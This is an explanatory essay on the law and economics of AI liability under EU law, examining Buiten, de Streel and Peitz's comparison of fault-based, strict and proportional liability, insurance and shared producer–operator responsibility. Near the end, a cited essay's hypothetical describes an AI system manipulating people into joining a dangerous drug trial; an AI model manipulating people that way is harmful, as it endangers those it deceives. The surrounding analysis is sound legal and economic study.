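# The law and economics of AI liability: the analysis by Buiten, de Streel and Peitz

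## The paper, the liability rules it examines and the gaps AI opens

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system injures someone or destroys property, the victim, the firm that made the system or the person who chose to use it must bear the loss. Miriam Buiten, Alexandre de Streel and Martin Peitz use economics to ask who should bear it under European Union (EU) law. They look for the rule that minimises the total cost to society of accidents and the precautions against them. They focus on non-contractual liability, the duty to compensate someone for harm when no contract between the two parties governs it. For example, a pedestrian run over by a self-driving car has no contract with the carmaker, so what she can recover from it depends on non-contractual liability rules.

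Buiten, de Streel and Peitz argue that AI moves control from users to producers, and that liability should move with it. Producers are the firms that make the AI system or product, or a component of it. Some liability should stay with operators, the owners or users who decide to employ a system and can supervise it, because they choose where it runs and benefit from it. The authors would make operators strictly liable (liable whatever care they took) only in particular sectors or applications. They would also lower the standard of proof for victims, who may have a clear injury but no way to show whose mistake caused it.

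### Three versions and their backing

The analysis exists in three versions. The first, *EU liability rules for the age of artificial intelligence* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2021), is a long report for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank. A shorter working paper, *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2022), keeps the economic model almost word for word but drops the report's case studies on self-driving cars, clinical software and household robots. It came out in October 2022 but still describes the EU's review of its product liability rules as expected later that year, although the European Commission, the EU's executive, had published its proposals in September. The journal article, *The law and economics of AI liability* (Buiten, De Streel and Peitz, 2023), evaluates both of the Commission's proposals, according to its abstract.

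When the report appeared, Buiten was an assistant professor of law and economics at St. Gallen, de Streel a professor of European law at Namur and an academic co-director of CERRE, and Peitz a professor of economics at Mannheim. Two CERRE members, Google and Vodafone, supported the project. Representatives of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, and of three Commission departments took part in discussions. CERRE states that the three worked in strict academic independence and that the sponsors bear no responsibility for the contents. Google sells software of the kind at issue, but the recommendations do not obviously follow a software company's interest. Such a company might welcome their opposition to a general regime of strict liability for high-risk AI, but it might not welcome their proposals to extend product liability to software and make court cases easier for victims.

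### What a victim has to prove

In one of the report's case studies, Buiten and colleagues recount how a robot vacuum cleaner clung to a floor heater in an American house in 2019, caught fire and burned the house down. In Hawaii, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *HFD says Kailua home fire accidental, linked to robot vacuum*, an investigator traced another house fire to a robot vacuum that had knocked a heat gun to the floor, switching it on. Nobody was at home, and the fire department put the damage at $760,000.

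Suppose a fire like the first one breaks out in the EU and spreads to the house next door, and the neighbour wants compensation from the vacuum's owner. Member states usually apply fault-based liability, under which the injurer pays only if they failed to take the care the law required. The neighbour then has to prove three things.

- *Fault.* The owner broke a law, or fell short of the caution that one can expect of a reasonable person. Courts expect more of professionals.
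- *Damage.* The neighbour suffered a loss that the law recognises. A burned house presents no difficulty.
- *Causation.* The owner's fault led to the damage. Often it is enough that it contributed.

If the neighbour fails on any one of these, she recovers nothing.

A rebuttable presumption keeps all three conditions, but the court takes one or two of them as proved unless the defendant disproves them. National laws already use such presumptions, for example against the owner of a building that causes damage, or against parents for what their children do. Under a presumption of fault, the vacuum's owner would have to show that she had used and maintained the robot properly. She is better placed to do this than the neighbour, because she knows where the heater stood and whether it was on. If nobody can find out what happened, the defendant loses, because the presumption puts the burden of proof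 on the defendant.

Strict liability removes the requirement to prove fault. The neighbour would still have to prove her damage and that the robot caused it, but the owner could not escape liability by showing that she had been careful. Legislators have mostly kept this rule for dangerous activities, such as running a nuclear power plant or driving a car, and for animals, whose behaviour nobody fully controls. The law usually limits strict liability, for example by excluding certain kinds of damage or capping the total, and a victim who wants more has to bring a fault-based claim as well. Some legislators also make insurance compulsory.

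Member states differ a good deal in how widely they apply strict liability to the keepers of things. French law makes the keeper strictly liable when the thing played an active role in causing the harm. German law imposes strict liability only in isolated cases, such as motor vehicles, and otherwise makes the keeper liable only for neglecting a duty of safety. A single European rule of strict liability for AI operators would therefore change much more in some countries than in others, which is one reason Buiten, de Streel and Peitz hesitate to recommend it.

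### A strict regime that requires a defect

The neighbour also has a claim against the vacuum's producer, and so does the owner, who has lost her own house. The first Product Liability Directive, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985), makes producers liable for damage caused by a defect in their product. The claimant has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given how the producer presented it, how one could reasonably expect it to be used, and when it went into circulation.

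The preamble's term is "liability without fault", and lawyers usually call the regime strict, because liability depends on the state of the product, not on the producer's conduct. If one vacuum in a hundred thousand leaves the factory with a dead temperature sensor and causes a fire, the producer has to pay under the directive even if it inspects its machines as well as anyone could, whereas under a fault-based rule it would owe nothing.

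But a producer does not pay for every harm its product causes. The product must be defective, and a kitchen knife is not defective just because it cuts its owner. When the complaint is about the design of a whole product line, the test for defect is close to the test for fault. Asking whether people may expect a robot vacuum to stay off a hot floor heater is nearly the same as asking whether a reasonable designer would have made it do so. The producer also avoids liability if it proves that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Buiten and colleagues note that some scholars regard the directive as fault-based because it requires a defect. The label matters less than how readily courts find defects, because the more readily they do, the more the regime works like strict liability rather than a fault-based rule.

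Under the directive, a court may reduce or refuse the owner's compensation if her carelessness contributed to the fire. The neighbour's claim against the producer is not reduced, because a third party's carelessness does not limit the producer's liability. The owner can claim for the house but not for the vacuum, since the directive excludes damage to the defective product itself. It also sets a lower threshold of 500 ECU (the unit of account that preceded the euro) for property damage. The working paper wrongly lists damage to the product as recoverable and describes the threshold as a ceiling, but its economic argument does not depend on either point.

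The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces the 1985 directive for products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to older products.

### How AI makes these things hard to prove

Courts dealt with claims over house fires long before robots existed. To find out what AI changes, Buiten and colleagues start with the characteristics of AI that an expert group listed for the Commission in 2019, and focus on complexity, opacity and autonomy.

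AI products are complex because they combine interdependent hardware, software, data and network services, often from different firms. A problem in one part may therefore show up in another. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz concede that this complexity is not new, since cars also have many suppliers and the existing rules cope with them.

Opacity means that even programmers may be unable to trace how a given input led to a given output. It is common in machine learning, where a system's behaviour comes from patterns in data instead of rules written by people. Many people have called for explainable systems as the remedy. In the 2021 report, Buiten and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because explanations cost money, may reduce performance and may not be feasible for the more advanced systems. Liability rules will therefore have to work for opaque systems. Opacity is also not entirely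 unique to AI, since patients do not understand how their medicines work either, and courts rely on experts.

Buiten, de Streel and Peitz see autonomy as what is new about AI, and they distinguish it from automation. A washing machine is automated, and its programme fixes in advance what it will do. An autonomous system may respond to an input in a way that nobody determined beforehand, which is also why such systems are useful. They mention C-Path, a machine-learning program for cancer diagnosis, which found indicators of breast cancer that contradicted the prevailing medical view. But when a system causes harm by doing something people did not expect, it is hard to blame a person for it.

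From here the authors arrive at three gaps in the existing rules, and the vacuum runs into all of them.

It can be hard to establish that the owner of a robot vacuum was at fault. Leaving it running while the floor heater was on could be called improper use, but Buiten, de Streel and Peitz ask whether running it near a radiator fixed to the wall would also be negligent. Under the manual for the Roomba, a popular robot vacuum, owners should supervise small children and pets while it cleans, and the three would consider an owner negligent if she left small children alone with it. Yet producers sell these machines as a way to save time, and an owner who has to watch the machine loses that benefit. If she could not reasonably have foreseen what the robot would do, her fault could lie only in poor maintenance, poor supervision or the decision to switch it on. It is unclear, at least in some member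 states, whether switching it on could ever count as negligent. Fault is even harder to establish when a system gives advice. A doctor uses a diagnostic tool because it may detect what she misses, so it is hard to call her negligent for believing it.

**Proving causation.** The fire raises two causal questions. The first is whether the robot started it, which investigators can often answer, as they did in Hawaii. The second is why the robot went where it went, and AI makes this much harder to answer than the first. The robot may have shown no malfunction and driven around the floor as its makers intended. Developers do not control such a system in the way a carmaker controls when an airbag opens. To win against the producer, the claimant may have to show whether the trouble lay in the original programming, in later training or in something about the room, and then connect that to the fire.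 This difficulty helps to explain the appeal of strict operator liability, under which the neighbour would need to answer only the first question.

**Dividing responsibility.** The owner can argue that a vacuum which fails to avoid a heater is defective. The producer can reply that nobody should run it over a heater that is on. The producer's liability depends on what counts as a defect, and the owner's depends on the duty of care owed as operator. If courts interpret both narrowly, the neighbour bears the loss, even though everyone agrees that the vacuum started the fire. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz expect responsibility to shift towards producers as systems grow more autonomous, but they consider it unsettled where the shift should stop. Even an AI system that works well will sometimes cause harm, and each time someone has to decide whether the harm reveals a defect. A sensor maker, a software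 firm and a supplier of training data may also have contributed to the product, and each has reason to blame the others.

### The premise that AI is generally safer

Early in the working paper, Buiten and colleagues say they expect AI to be "generally safer than non-AI counterparts". They therefore do not conclude that AI is a new danger and that the law should be especially tough on those who make and use it. If AI is safer, leaving it unused also causes harm, since people will go on doing the same task in a less safe way. The report's chapter on healthcare shows how liability could lead to this. A doctor who has to pay when she follows a tool's bad advice, but faces no liability when she leaves the tool off, has a reason to leave it off, even if using it would reduce the total number of errors.

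This is an assumption, and Buiten, de Streel and Peitz offer rather little support for it. Their best household example is the robot lawnmower, whose blades stop when something comes near. On road safety, they cite material from Tesla and Waymo, which have an interest in self-driving cars appearing safe. They say that accidents with robot vacuums appear to be rare and that ordinary vacuum cleaners injure people too, but they don't compare accident rates. Also, when a robot cleans an empty house, nobody is there to switch it off.

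Buiten, de Streel and Peitz qualify the premise by noting that a system that shares a task with a person is safer than the person alone only if the person supervises it properly, and people often do not. The driver who died in a Tesla in 2018 was playing a game on his phone when he should have been monitoring the car. In the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, in 2018 and 2019, an automated control system acted on a faulty sensor reading, and Boeing had left that system out of the pilots' manual. A fully autonomous machine might be safer than a human being while a half-autonomous one is more dangerous than either, so even if the premise holds for AI in general, it may not hold for a particular product.

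Several of the paper's policy conclusions depend on the premise that AI is safer than what it replaces, although the formal comparison of fault-based and strict liability does not, as far as it concerns how much care a firm takes. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz worry that strict liability would hold the use of AI below its efficient level, and they object to making producers pay for every harm an autonomous system causes. Both arguments rely on the benefits that society loses when people use less AI. If a product turns out to be more dangerous than the one it replaces, safety becomes a reason to use it less, and a rule that discourages its use would do some good.

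## Strict liability or fault when one firm controls the risk

The formal comparison starts with a firm that alone decides how safe its AI system will be. It can test more, hire outside certifiers, keep a human supervisor or design a clearer interface. Each further euro spent on care usually prevents less harm than the one before, so Buiten and colleagues take efficient care as the goal rather than zero risk. Care is efficient when one more euro spent on it prevents exactly one euro of expected harm.

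### Why the two rules produce equal care

Let X be the harm in euros if the system fails, and p0 the actual probability of failure, which the firm chooses through its precautions. The cost of care, C(1−p0), rises ever more steeply as the system's reliability, 1−p0, improves. With efficient care, the probability of failure would be p*.

Under strict liability the firm pays X whenever the system fails, so it minimises

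p0·X + C(1−p0).

Under strict liability, if the firm lowers its probability of failure, p0, by a small amount, it saves X times that amount in expected damages, where X is the harm from a failure. It also spends C′ times that amount on care, where C′ is the marginal cost of reliability. The firm keeps lowering p0 until the saving equals the added cost, at X = C′(1−p0). Because the firm bears all of the harm and the cost of preventing it, this is also the socially optimal probability of failure, p*.

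Under the fault-based rule that Buiten and colleagues use, the firm pays only for the risk it adds to the efficient level. It minimises

(p0−p*)·X + C(1−p0).

The two expressions differ only by p*·X, which does not depend on how careful the firm is. This term drops out of the marginal calculation, so the condition is again X = C′(1−p0). A firm that gets below p* pays no damages and earns no reward, so it has no reason to take more care.

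A court awards damages only after a failure, so it must convert this excess risk into a sum of money. Because failures happen with probability p0, an award of X·(p0−p*)/p0 costs the firm (p0−p*)·X on average. In the paper's example, investigators conclude that p* was 1%, p0 was 5% and the harm was €1 million. The court awards four fifths of the harm, €800,000, whereas under strict liability it would award the full €1 million.

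Buiten, de Streel and Peitz give no figures for the cost of care. Suppose it is €100 divided by the failure probability. If the harm is €1 million, the efficient failure probability is 1%. The firm's total expected cost, care plus damages, is as follows.

| Failure probability | Cost of care | Total under strict liability | Total when the firm pays for excess risk | Total under textbook negligence |
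|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €2,000 | €52,000 | €42,000 | €52,000 |
| 2% | €5,000 | €25,000 | €15,000 | €25,000 |
| 1% | €10,000 | €20,000 | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| 0.5% | €20,000 | €25,000 | €20,000 | €20,000 |

Every rule makes 1% the cheapest choice.

### All of the harm or only the excess

The last column shows the rule found in most textbooks. A firm pays for all the harm if it fell short of the standard of care and nothing otherwise, so the careless firm in the example would owe €1 million. Buiten and colleagues also expect full damages where a court can observe fault directly and cheaply. Their fraction applies when carelessness shows up only as a higher risk.

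The legal argument for the fraction is about causation. If a careful firm would fail 1% of the time and this one fails 5% of the time, one failure in five would have happened anyway. The rule is known as proportional liability. Stremitzer and Tabbach (2014), in *The Robustness Case for Proportional Liability*, trace the reasoning to Mark Grady and to Kahan (1989), in *Causation and Incentives to Take Care under the Negligence Rule*. Both pointed out that a negligent injurer legally owes compensation only for harm that due care would have prevented. As Stremitzer and Tabbach describe it, Kahan's model assumes that courts can tell afterwards which accidents due care would have prevented. The careless firm would then pay €1 million for four failures out of five and nothing for the fifth, an average of €800,000 per failure.

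Courts often take a different approach. Stremitzer and Tabbach cite American cases in which proof that negligence raised the risk could be enough for full damages. A court could also require proof that negligence was more likely than not the cause. That would be worse for safety in the example, because a firm with a 2% failure rate could argue that half its failures would have happened anyway. The firm would then owe nothing and would not reduce its failure rate below 2%.

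The rules also lead to different results when a court sets too strict a standard. Suppose the court believes that efficient care leaves a risk of 0.8%. Under textbook negligence, the firm spends €12,500 to comply, because staying at 1% would cost it €20,000. Under proportional liability, it can stay at the efficient 1% for €12,000, of which €2,000 is expected damages. If the court instead accepts a risk of 2%, the firm stops at 2% under both rules.

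### What one failure tells a court

The court has to know both p0 and p* to arrive at €800,000. Under strict liability it needs neither, and can let the firm, which usually knows the system better, weigh risk against cost. For AI, p* is especially hard to determine because a more sophisticated system may be both more useful and less predictable.

Buiten and colleagues think this decides the choice between strict liability and fault in what they call a high-risk environment, where failures are rare and hit many people at once. Their example is hackers who steal personal data despite an AI system that should have detected them. The situation is different for a firm that has 10,000 household robots in use, each with an independent 1% chance of causing an accident in a year. About 100 accidents will occur, and chance alone will rarely push the number above 130. If the true rate is 5%, there will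 be about 500, so a court that sees 500 accidents can infer the failure rate without inspecting any robots. For such cases, Buiten and colleagues suggest that the firm could pay into a pool whenever accidents exceed the optimal number.

A court can learn far less from a single breach. A breach is five times as likely at a careless firm with a 5% risk as at a careful firm with a 1% risk, so if half of all firms are careless, there is a five in six chance that this one was. That is some evidence of carelessness, but the court still cannot tell whether p0 was 5% or 3%, and the award depends on the difference.

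The claim holds when a court has only the event as evidence, but courts usually have more. A court can ask which tests the firm skipped and which warnings it ignored, and it can find an airline negligent after a single plane crash without estimating how often the airline's planes would crash. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan wants American courts to go further and add to negligence law a malfunction doctrine like the one in product liability, which lets a court infer a defect from the way a product failed. The argument for strict liability is strong where a firm's conduct leaves little evidence, and it weakens as logs and test records improve.

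### What a careful firm still pays

A firm that takes efficient care expects to pay nothing under fault-based liability. Under strict liability, it still expects to pay p*·X, which is €10,000 here. This expected payment does not change how much care the firm takes, but it may change whether the firm offers the system and on what scale. The finding that both rules lead to the same level of care assumes that the firm is in the market.

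Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, explained why even careful people drive too much under negligence. They still hit pedestrians sometimes but owe nothing when they do, so they consider only their own enjoyment when deciding how much to drive. Under strict liability, they make a trip only if it is worth more to them than the expected harm. Careful taxi firms also pay nothing for accidents under negligence, so fares are too low and people take too many rides.

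The effect is different when the victims are the firm's own customers. Diners who know the risk of food poisoning count it as part of the price of a meal, so even under negligence they buy the right number of meals. If they underestimate the risk, they buy too many. Under strict liability the price includes the expected harm, so diners buy the right number even if they misjudge the risk. People who buy robots seldom know how often the robots fail, and a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car never chose to buy anything, so by Shavell's reasoning both cases favour strict liability.

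The extra €10,000 can also deter a firm from going ahead with a system that would benefit society overall. Suppose a firm would earn €6,000 from a new system after paying for care. Under fault-based liability it goes ahead even though the expected harm exceeds its profit, whereas strict liability deters it. If the system also brings €7,000 of benefits to people who do not pay for them, society would gain €3,000 from it, but strict liability still deters the firm. Buiten and colleagues expect such outside benefits from AI, partly because it may replace something more dangerous and partly because progress in one field helps others.

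The strength of the replacement argument depends on who pays for harm caused by the older technology. Most jurisdictions already make drivers strictly liable. If a self-driving car causes half as many accidents as a human driver, its operator pays half as much in damages, so strict liability favours the safer car. But doctors usually pay only when they are at fault. If the maker of a diagnostic system had to pay for every error, the system could look more expensive than a doctor even if it made fewer mistakes.

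The firm can pass part of the cost on to customers. Buiten and colleagues also note that strict liability strengthens the case for public support of innovation. They quote the legal scholar Gerhard Wagner, who regards protection from liability as a subsidy for dangerous activities.

### Liability and innovation

Liability can also encourage innovation. A firm that pays for accidents has a reason to invent safer designs, and people may adopt a product sooner if they trust it. Buiten and colleagues cite a study of medical implants by the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo on this point. The study's title, *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, implies that liability sometimes discourages innovation, so the citation is weak support for the claim that liability encourages it.

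Spending on safety research may also slow a product's development. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, model a firm that divides a fixed budget between developing a product and investigating its harms, so more investigation makes successful development less likely. Once the product is on the market, a regulator can investigate it, fine the firm if there is proof of harm, or try to ban the product without proof. Figueroa and colleagues find that when these powers lead the regulator to act efficiently, the firm does not investigate at all. If the regulator would allow the product without evidence, evidence of harm only brings a fine. If the regulator would otherwise ban the product, evidence can keep it on the market, but the fine then takes all the profit.

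This is a model of regulators. Strict liability in court works differently because the firm pays for the harm whether or not it looked for the risk beforehand. Figueroa and colleagues cite Shavell's earlier result that strict liability motivates firms to find out about risks. In their own model, finding out can also reduce innovation, more so in aerospace than in algorithmic pricing.

### Victims who could have been more careful

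A victim who expects full compensation has less reason to avoid an accident. Buiten and colleagues count this against strict liability. The standard remedy is a defence of contributory negligence, under which a careless victim can lose some or all of the compensation, as in the 1985 Product Liability Directive.

The defence gives victims a reason to take care but not to limit their activity. In Shavell's example, pedestrians under strict liability with this defence cross the road carefully but walk too many miles, because a careful pedestrian bears no loss. Under negligence, drivers take care but drive too many miles. Shavell proves that no rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can get both activity levels right, since each side would have to bear all the losses. The choice then depends on whose activity it is more important to restrain. For delivery robots on a pavement, it is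 surely more important to restrain the robots, as few people would want pedestrians to walk less.

The defence also requires evidence of what the victim did. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, a working paper on AI that acts as a doctor, says this evidence may be missing in medicine. If the medical record separates the AI's errors from the patient's failure to follow instructions and from the natural course of the disease, fault-based liability works as the standard theory predicts. If the record does not clearly separate these causes, the payment that disciplines the AI may also insure patients who ignored its advice.

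### Firms that cannot pay

Suppose the firm can no longer pay for all the harm it causes: it has assets of €200,000 and faces strict liability for the same harm of €1 million. Cutting the probability of failure by one percentage point still prevents €10,000 of expected harm, but it saves the firm only €2,000, which is 1% of its assets. With the cost of care assumed in the table, the firm would stop reducing the probability of failure at about 2.2%.

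Fault-based liability can cope better with this problem. Take a firm with €300,000. Under strict liability it would stop at about 1.8%. Under either textbook negligence or proportional liability it goes all the way to 1%, because meeting the standard costs €10,000 and frees it from liability, whereas the cheapest way of falling short costs it about €11,000. In this example a firm needs only €250,000 in assets to take efficient care under the fault-based rules, and €1 million under strict liability. Stremitzer and Tabbach show more generally that when injurers may be insolvent and courts make mistakes, proportional liability does better than strict liability, provided that the court's standard is at or above the efficient level. (The figures here assume that spending on care leaves the firm's assets intact. If it does not, a poor firm may even take too much care, because money spent on precautions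 is money that victims cannot collect.)

A firm's limited assets complicate the case for strict liability in high-risk environments. When a breach harms a million people at once, the court lacks the information to judge fault easily, which favours strict liability. But such a breach can also bankrupt the firm, and that is a reason to prefer a fault-based rule if the court can apply one.

With compulsory insurance, victims receive the full €1 million even if the firm lacks the money, and a firm that cannot afford the premium cannot carry on the activity. Buiten and colleagues accept that this would partly solve the problem of insolvent start-ups, but they object that it weakens the incentive to reduce harm and could be costly. They are right about the incentive if the insurance gives full cover at a flat premium, because the firm's saving from reducing the risk by one percentage point then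 falls from €2,000 to nothing.

If the insurer can observe care and sets the premium to match the expected harm, however, the same improvement lowers the premium by €10,000, which gives the firm the full incentive that its own small assets could not. Even an insurer that measures care crudely improves on the €2,000 that an uninsured firm would save, provided it passes on a little over a fifth of the reduction in risk. A policy that leaves the first €200,000 of any loss with the firm would also preserve the incentive the firm had without insurance, as long as it keeps that much in reserve. Car insurers already encourage care with driving advice and premium discounts, as *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) points out.

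Insurance also matters because a 1% chance of losing €1 million is worse for a small firm than a certain loss of €10,000, although the calculations above treat the two as equal. Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, therefore judge liability rules by how well they spread risk as well as by how well they deter harm. A start-up that cannot insure itself may stay out of a market even if it expects to make money there. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) notes that liability would raise barriers to entry, but cites scholars who expect the AI industry to produce natural monopolies regardless.

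It is uncertain whether AI firms can buy such cover. According to the blog tianpan.co (2026), the insurance-data company Verisk released standard wording in January 2026 that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. Where older policies do not mention AI, insurers and customers argue over whether a claim is covered. Armilla, backed by the insurers Chaucer and Axis Capital, launched a specialist policy in 2025 that requires continuing assessments of the customer's model. That comes closer to insurance that tracks how much care the customer takes, though a blog post is weak evidence about a whole market. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that the mainstream case for making AI firms strictly liable, which relies on their liability insurance to compensate victims, is biased in favour of that rule.

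### Harms too large for anyone to pay

Some harms might exceed both the firm's assets and any insurance it can buy. Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, study products, such as self-driving vehicles, that cause ordinary accidents and also carry a small risk of enormous harm. They find that making the firm pay damages above the actual harm for the ordinary accidents can help.

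In a hypothetical example, a system has a 1% chance of causing a €1 million accident and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a €10 billion disaster, so each risk represents €10,000 of expected harm. If the firm is worth €50 million, it can't pay more than that, so the disaster adds only €50 to its expected payment. Doubling its liability for the ordinary accident raises the expected payment to about €20,000, which matches the total expected harm. The firm then has a reason to give the system less autonomy, which Chen and Hua find can benefit society even if it harms research and development.

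The method works when research reduces AI's risks in general, but not when a firm could direct research at the disaster alone. In the example, a safeguard that halves the chance of the disaster prevents €5,000 of expected harm but saves the firm only €25, however much it has to pay for ordinary accidents. Chen and Hua conclude that liability cannot achieve full efficiency in this case and that regulation limiting the extreme risk can do better.

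An essay in the magazine Noema proposes a version for the courts. If an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have become an uninsurable catastrophe, the firm would pay punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked. The essay's example is a system that manipulates people into joining a dangerous drug trial. Because the extra payment depends on how close the disaster was, the rule could reward firms for safeguards aimed only at disasters. But the court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen, which is harder than finding p0 after a failure.

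The Future of Life Institute (2026), an organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology, has drafted a model bill for American states that would make developers of the most advanced AI models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. A developer could not use as a defence that its model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. Victims would not have to prove fault, but a liability rule alone cannot make a developer pay more than it owns.

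## Dividing liability among producers and operators

The comparison of strict liability with fault assumed that only one firm controls the risk. Most AI products have several makers and at least one operator, and more than one of them may be able to prevent an accident. Buiten and colleagues reduce this to two parties and study two extreme cases. The parties' precautions are either substitutes, so that precautions by one party are enough, or complements, so that one party's precautions are useless unless the other party takes precautions too. In both cases the court sees the harm but cannot tell which party was careless.

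### When one party's care is enough

Suppose that either better sensors or a fence would stop a warehouse robot from hitting people. The maker would pay for the sensors and the warehouse for the fence. The risk then depends on what the two spend in total, C, and the efficient amount satisfies

p′(C)·X + 1 = 0,

where p′(C) is the change in the probability of harm when someone spends one more euro (a negative number) and X is again the harm.

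If the court splits the harm equally, each party pays X/2 after an accident, and spending stops where

p′(C)·X/2 + 1 = 0.

Whoever spends a euro on care gets only half the benefit, so the parties stop spending when the last euro still prevents two euros of harm instead of one. With the figures from the single-firm example, where the harm is €1 million and care costs €100 divided by the probability of failure, the two parties together spend about €7,100 instead of the efficient €10,000, and the risk is 1.4% instead of 1%.

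The problem changes a little when care is all or nothing. Suppose either the fence or the sensors would prevent €20,000 of expected harm. If each costs €12,000, nobody buys it, since each party would save only €10,000. If each costs about €8,000, each party would buy it if it had to but would prefer to wait for the other, and the one that gives in may not be the one with the lower cost.

The remedy is to make one party bear the whole loss, ideally the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. Lawmakers may not know who that is. Buiten and colleagues point out that lawmakers can then pick either party, as long as the two can bargain with each other. Suppose they pick the robot's maker, who could add sensors for €15,000, while the warehouse could build a fence for €6,000. Either measure would cut the risk from 5% to 3%. The maker expects to pay €45,000 for sensors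 and damages. If the warehouse took over the liability and built the fence, it would expect to pay €36,000 for the fence and damages. Both gain if the warehouse does this in return for a discount on the robot of between €36,000 and €45,000.

Negotiating over liability works for two firms that already have a contract. In the 2021 report, Buiten and colleagues explain why it would not work for bystanders, who are too numerous to negotiate with and know too little about the risk. Nor would it work for most households. Someone who buys a robot vacuum accepts the terms on offer, and could not pay €1 million in damages if she took over the liability.

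### When both parties have to take care

A self-driving car needs both reliable sensors and working software, and a fault in either raises the risk sharply. Similarly, a security update protects nobody unless the producer writes it and the owner installs it.

In the working paper's example, the harm is again €1 million. The probability of an accident is 3% if both parties take care and 5% otherwise, so care by both reduces expected harm by €20,000. If care costs each party €8,000 and each bears half of the harm, one party's expected cost, care plus damages, is as follows.

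| | The other party takes care | The other party does not |
|---|---|---|
| It takes care | €23,000 | €33,000 |
| It does not | €25,000 | €25,000 |

A party that expects the other to be careful saves €2,000 by being careful too. If it expects the other to be careless, its €8,000 would be wasted. Care is the better bet only for a party that thinks the other at least 80% likely to take care. Two careful parties have no reason to change, but neither do two careless ones, although carelessness costs society €4,000 more. Economists call this a coordination failure. (At one point Buiten and colleagues compare the joint cost of care with p0·X, which is €50,000 here. The right comparison is with the €20,000 that care saves, as they write a few lines earlier.)

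Their remedy is to require verifiable proof of effort, so that a party that cannot prove in court that it took care bears the whole loss. This example assumes that the parties still split the loss if neither has proof. If the other party is careless, taking care and documenting it costs €8,000, while doing nothing costs €25,000. If the other party is careful, taking care and documenting it costs €23,000, while doing nothing costs €50,000. Each party is now better off taking care, whatever it expects the other to do.

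Test logs and maintenance records could supply the proof. But to avoid paying for everything, the parties would also take precautions that cost more than they save. If care cost each of them €15,000, they would together spend €30,000 to save €20,000. Courts therefore have to know which precautions are worth demanding, and one advantage of strict liability was that they did not need to.

### A mistake about adjustable care

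Care is usually a matter of degree, since a firm can run a hundred tests or a thousand. Buiten and colleagues claim that when the parties can adjust how much complement care they take, they will always take too little, and that damages equal to the harm cannot correct this. The proof in footnote 60 of the working paper contains a mistake.

The probability of harm there depends on whichever party spends less, p(min{C1, C2}), and each party bears half of the harm. The most that two rational parties will each spend, c, satisfies

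p′(c)·X/2 + 1 = 0.

The cost to society is the expected harm plus what both parties spend, p(c)·X + 2c. This is lowest when

p′(c)·X + 2 = 0.

Dividing the second equation by two gives the first, so the best outcome the parties can sustain is the efficient one. Buiten and colleagues write the social condition as p′(c)·X + 1 = 0, which leaves out one party's cost.

At the efficient level, the last two euros spent, one by each party, prevent two euros of harm. If one party spends a euro less, all of that harm returns and the party bears half of it, which cancels out its saving. If the costs in the earlier curve are divided equally between the parties, each would spend €5,000 and the risk would be 1%. Under the footnote's condition, each would spend about €7,100 and the risk would fall to 0.7%, but the total cost to society would rise from €20,000 to about €21,200. The coordination problem remains,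 however, because when both parties spend less than €5,000, neither has a reason to spend more unless the other does too.

The parties take too little care when the complements are imperfect, for example when good software can make up for some of a sensor's errors. A party that spends one euro less on care then causes only about one euro of extra harm and bears 50 cents of it. Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this result in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). If each member's effort contributes smoothly to a joint result and the members share exactly that result, no way of sharing it makes all of them work efficiently.

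The parties also take too little care when their shares of liability do not match their costs of care. Suppose care costs one party €12,000 and the other €4,000, and together they save €20,000. Care is worth taking, because the saving exceeds the total cost of €16,000. But with equal shares the first party would spend €12,000 to save €10,000, so it does nothing, which makes the other's care useless. Shares of three quarters and one quarter would solve this. A court is unlikely to know the costs, but a carmaker and its sensor supplier may know them and can write suitable shares into their contract. Buiten and colleagues conclude that contracts cannot cure the lack of care, which is true for imperfect complements but not for the perfect complements they model.

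### Charging each party for the whole excess

Where sharing the harm leads to too little care, each party must bear more than its share. Buiten and colleagues adopt a rule from Robert Cooter and Ariel Porat's *Total Liability for Excessive Harm* (2007), under which each party pays for all of the excess risk. In the example, two of the five percentage points of risk are excess, so after an accident each party owes two fifths of the harm, or €400,000. At a 5% risk, each party pays €20,000 on average, which is the full amount that care by both would save. The party whose care costs €12,000 now takes care if it expects the other to. A party whose care costs €8,000 takes care if it thinks the other is at least 40% likely to do so, down from 80%.

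These incentives depend on the court being able to tell whether p0 exceeded p*. When both parties are careful, the risk of an accident is still 3%, and they should owe nothing if one happens. If the court cannot distinguish them from careless parties and charges €400,000 after every accident, careful parties expect to pay €12,000 each and careless ones €20,000. Taking care then saves each party €8,000, which is no more than the care costs.

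The victim receives €800,000 and is left €200,000 short. If each party instead had to pay for all of the harm, both would again have full incentives to take care, but the victim would collect €2 million for a loss of €1 million. Even the Cooter and Porat rule keeps total payments below the harm only if care removes less than half of the risk. If care had reduced the risk from 5% to 1%, each party would owe €800,000 and the victim would profit by €600,000, which would leave the victim little reason to avoid the accident.

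### What producers and operators control

A producer designs the safety features and the interface, while an operator supervises the system and keeps it updated. Their precautions are sometimes substitutes, since a driver who watches the road can correct a mistake that more testing would have prevented. They can also be complements, because the driver's attention is useless if the interface leaves her no time to react.

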